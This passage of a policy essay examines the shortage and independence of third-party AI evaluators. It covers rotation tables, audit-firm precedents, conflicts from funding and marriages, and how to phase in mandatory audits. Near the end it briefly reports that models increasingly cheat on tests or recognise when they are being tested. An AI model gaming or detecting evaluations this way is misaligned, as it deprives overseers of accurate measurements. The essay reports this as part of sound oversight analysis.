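| If only one of the two has to leave | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| If one has to leave and an evaluator with no conflicts enters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| If both leave, but B and C had no business with developers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Together, the rules leave developer 1 with no evaluators and developer 2 with one, though each rule looks modest on its own. Developers 3, 4 and 5 have exactly two each, so a lottery could not change the outcome, and those developers would know in advance who would evaluate them.

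The last row is more encouraging, because a ban on advisory work and sales alliances makes full rotation possible. B and C no longer have conflicts at developers 1, 2 and 3, so the ban helps here even though the lost income might be expected to shrink the pool of evaluators. A legislature that wants rotation should therefore ban these ties some years before rotation starts, so that old ones can lapse. Otherwise a developer could shrink the pool, deliberately or not, by buying something from every evaluator it might face.

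The shortage of evaluators also weakens punishment. Even with no rotation rule, expelling E would leave developer 1 with only D. Liability could leave developers with no evaluator, because the few that exist could all refuse the work, as the credit rating agencies did. Protected publication and handover of unresolved findings are least affected, since neither requires an additional evaluator.

### Too few auditors, or too many

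Company auditing has so few large firms that regulators cannot risk losing one. In 2002 Arthur Andersen collapsed after American prosecutors charged it with destroying documents about Enron, and the five largest audit firms became four. In a 2008 report, the US Government Accountability Office found that those four audited 98 percent of American public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. In its survey, 82 percent of large companies said they could choose from three firms at most, and the ban on audit firms advising their audit clients was part of the reason.

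In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters it had sold to wealthy clients. It paid $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it kept to a settlement. They probably did so partly because they feared that convicting KPMG would leave only three large audit firms, though they also had its employees and clients to consider. A firm that is too important to close faces a smaller *F*, the penalty for exposure in the earlier inequality.

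Competition for customers can make evaluators more lenient, so regulators should not necessarily want as many evaluators as possible. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers choose the garage, and a garage that fails a car may lose the customer. Allowing for differences between the cars, the researchers found that garages with more nearby competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business.

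This study inferred leniency from pass rates, and areas with many garages may differ in ways not captured in the data. But the result fits what plants did in Gujarat, and the pressure to be lenient could be worse in AI, where each client matters far more to an evaluator than one driver does to a garage.

The state also capped the price of a test, so garages could not compete much on price and had more reason to compete on leniency. A fund that paid every AI evaluator a flat fee but let developers choose among them could create the same incentive, so evaluators paid from a pool also need to be assigned to developers rather than chosen by them.

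Enlarging the pool of evaluators is safer when they are assigned than when developers choose them. If each evaluator has an independent 25 percent chance of being lenient, a developer free to choose can find a lenient one 76 percent of the time in a pool of five, and almost always in a pool of 20. Random assignment gives the developer a lenient evaluator 25 percent of the time with either pool.

### Friends, funders and shared beliefs

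Financial rules do not cover friendships, marriages or shared worldviews. In a statement that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

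The accountants' code bars people from an audit team if their spouse is a director of the client. If METR's dates are right, the investigation probably would have complied with that rule, but a reasonable outsider would still want to know about the marriage. California's AB 1405 might cover such cases, and Illinois might at least require the auditor to disclose them. Evaluators' own rules can be narrower. Apollo Research's published recusal rule, for example, mentions only financial interests.

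Donors are a more distant influence. Gyges points out that the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety grantmaker, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, but Gyges says that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits to having no proof. METR also receives donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

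The industry's voluntary standard, AEF-1, does not solve these problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, is too lenient about family and friends, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could easily fix most of this by disclosing more. Friendships are harder to define, but a rule could at least cover spouses, housemates and close relatives.

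Beliefs shared by evaluators and developers raise a separate concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most. Kalkar and colleagues report that its researchers see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share a view of AI's risks, and that they fear an ideological "monoculture". Some critics make a similar complaint about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and have long been concerned with AI risk.

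According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judge what models can do. This argument has considerable merit. Few people outside the developers have worked on the largest models, and METR's staff needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems to find the weaknesses they reported. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over its risk thresholds, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

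Still, experts don't all need to share the same priorities, and it isn't obvious which way shared priorities would bias them. Evaluators who worry about catastrophe may be stricter than most people about biological weapons, yet give little attention to discrimination or bad medical advice. They may also trust a developer whose staff talk about risk as they do, and be harsher on its rivals. A comparison of two developers would then be less reliable than the report on either one.

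The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them explain where they disagree. This is the best available remedy, though it requires more evaluators from a small pool. A team could also include one member from outside the field, such as a hospital safety investigator, to question assumptions that the others share.

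### Where more evaluators could come from

Governments can expand their own institutes, which do not need developers' fees. But these institutes recruit from the same small group of people and usually need the developers' permission to test. A government may also have its own reasons to favour a company. A public evaluator would be most useful as a reserve for when the private pool has nobody left, as with developer 1 in the example.

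Accounting, consulting and security firms have thousands of staff and many other clients. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. Such firms would bring in people from outside the field's social circle, but they would also bring more business ties to developers, such as Accenture's alliance with Anthropic.

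SpecialEvaluators don't have to do the whole assessment. An experienced auditor who doesn't know how to test for biological danger can still check whether a developer kept its records, followed its procedures and fixed problems found earlier. If these checks take up half the time of an assessment, giving them to ordinary auditors would let the specialists cover twice as many developers.

New specialist organisations need money before they have a reputation. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both fund and accredit them. They also need access to models, which is already scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get days instead of weeks, and that researchers often share a single connection to a model with a cap on its use. Doubling the number of evaluators on a connection without raising the cap would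 halve the queries available to each.

An evaluator would also have less to lose by offending a frontier developer if it had many other customers. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, which promotes IVOs, describes work of this kind, with tests of an AI agent that handles disputed insurance claims and of one that helps drivers navigate. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat", but few evaluators are that secure.

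Shared software makes it easier for new evaluators to enter the field. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. But evaluators who use the same tools may also make the same mistakes. To reduce this risk, they could share the software that runs tests but write their own questions and scoring rules.

AI agents could do much of the testing, and they will probably have to if models keep improving this fast. But the best agents run on models from the companies under evaluation. An evaluator that tests a developer using that developer's own model depends on the developer for tools as well as access, and the model may miss faults it shares with the one being tested. Using rival developers' models and having people check a sample of the results would reduce both problems. Automation does not stop models from cheating on tests or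 recognising them, which a former METR researcher told Axios they increasingly do.

Competing developers could also inspect each other. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. This would add a risk of spying to the usual conflict of interest between competitors.

### Waiting for evaluators, or creating demand for them

The case for delaying compulsory audits is that a mandate cannot create experts quickly. If audits become compulsory while only five organisations can do them, those organisations can charge what they like, rush the work or turn developers away. The EU had to postpone its deadlines for medical devices when too few certifiers qualified. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an early law could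 also lock in poor methods. An earlier draft of California's frontier AI law would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030 to give the industry time to grow.

The case for legislating first is that few people will build an evaluation business without customers, and developers have limited reason to become customers. Brundage and colleagues point out that under a voluntary system, responsible developers bear costs that careless ones avoid. Another reason not to wait is that Anthropic and OpenAI are choosing evaluators and negotiating terms now, so the organisations that exist when a law passes will mostly be those that developers found acceptable.

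A law that creates demand for audits does not guarantee that many will be published. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. Illinois avoids this weakness by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue.

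Governments can also limit supply by accident. Connecticut's new pilot programme, which Kalkar and colleagues describe, will approve at most five IVOs. A cap makes sense for a pilot, but a permanent one would recreate the problem shown in the table.

It would be better to legislate now and phase in the rules according to how many evaluators each needs. Rules on disclosing ties, limiting advisory work, protecting the right to publish and handing over findings could take effect at once. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments require audits of the AI they buy, which would create some demand for audits before a general mandate. Assigning evaluators to developers could start when every developer has at least three eligible evaluators, and rotating whole organisations when each developer has four or five. A requirement to use two evaluators should apply first to the most serious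 dangers and later to everything else.

It is better for the rules to take effect once there are enough eligible evaluators than on a set date alone, but developers could delay the rules by creating conflicts of interest that make evaluators ineligible. The law would therefore also need a final deadline, after which a public evaluator does any assessment that no private evaluator is eligible to do. The EU's Code instead excuses a developer that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator, so no outsider tests the risk.
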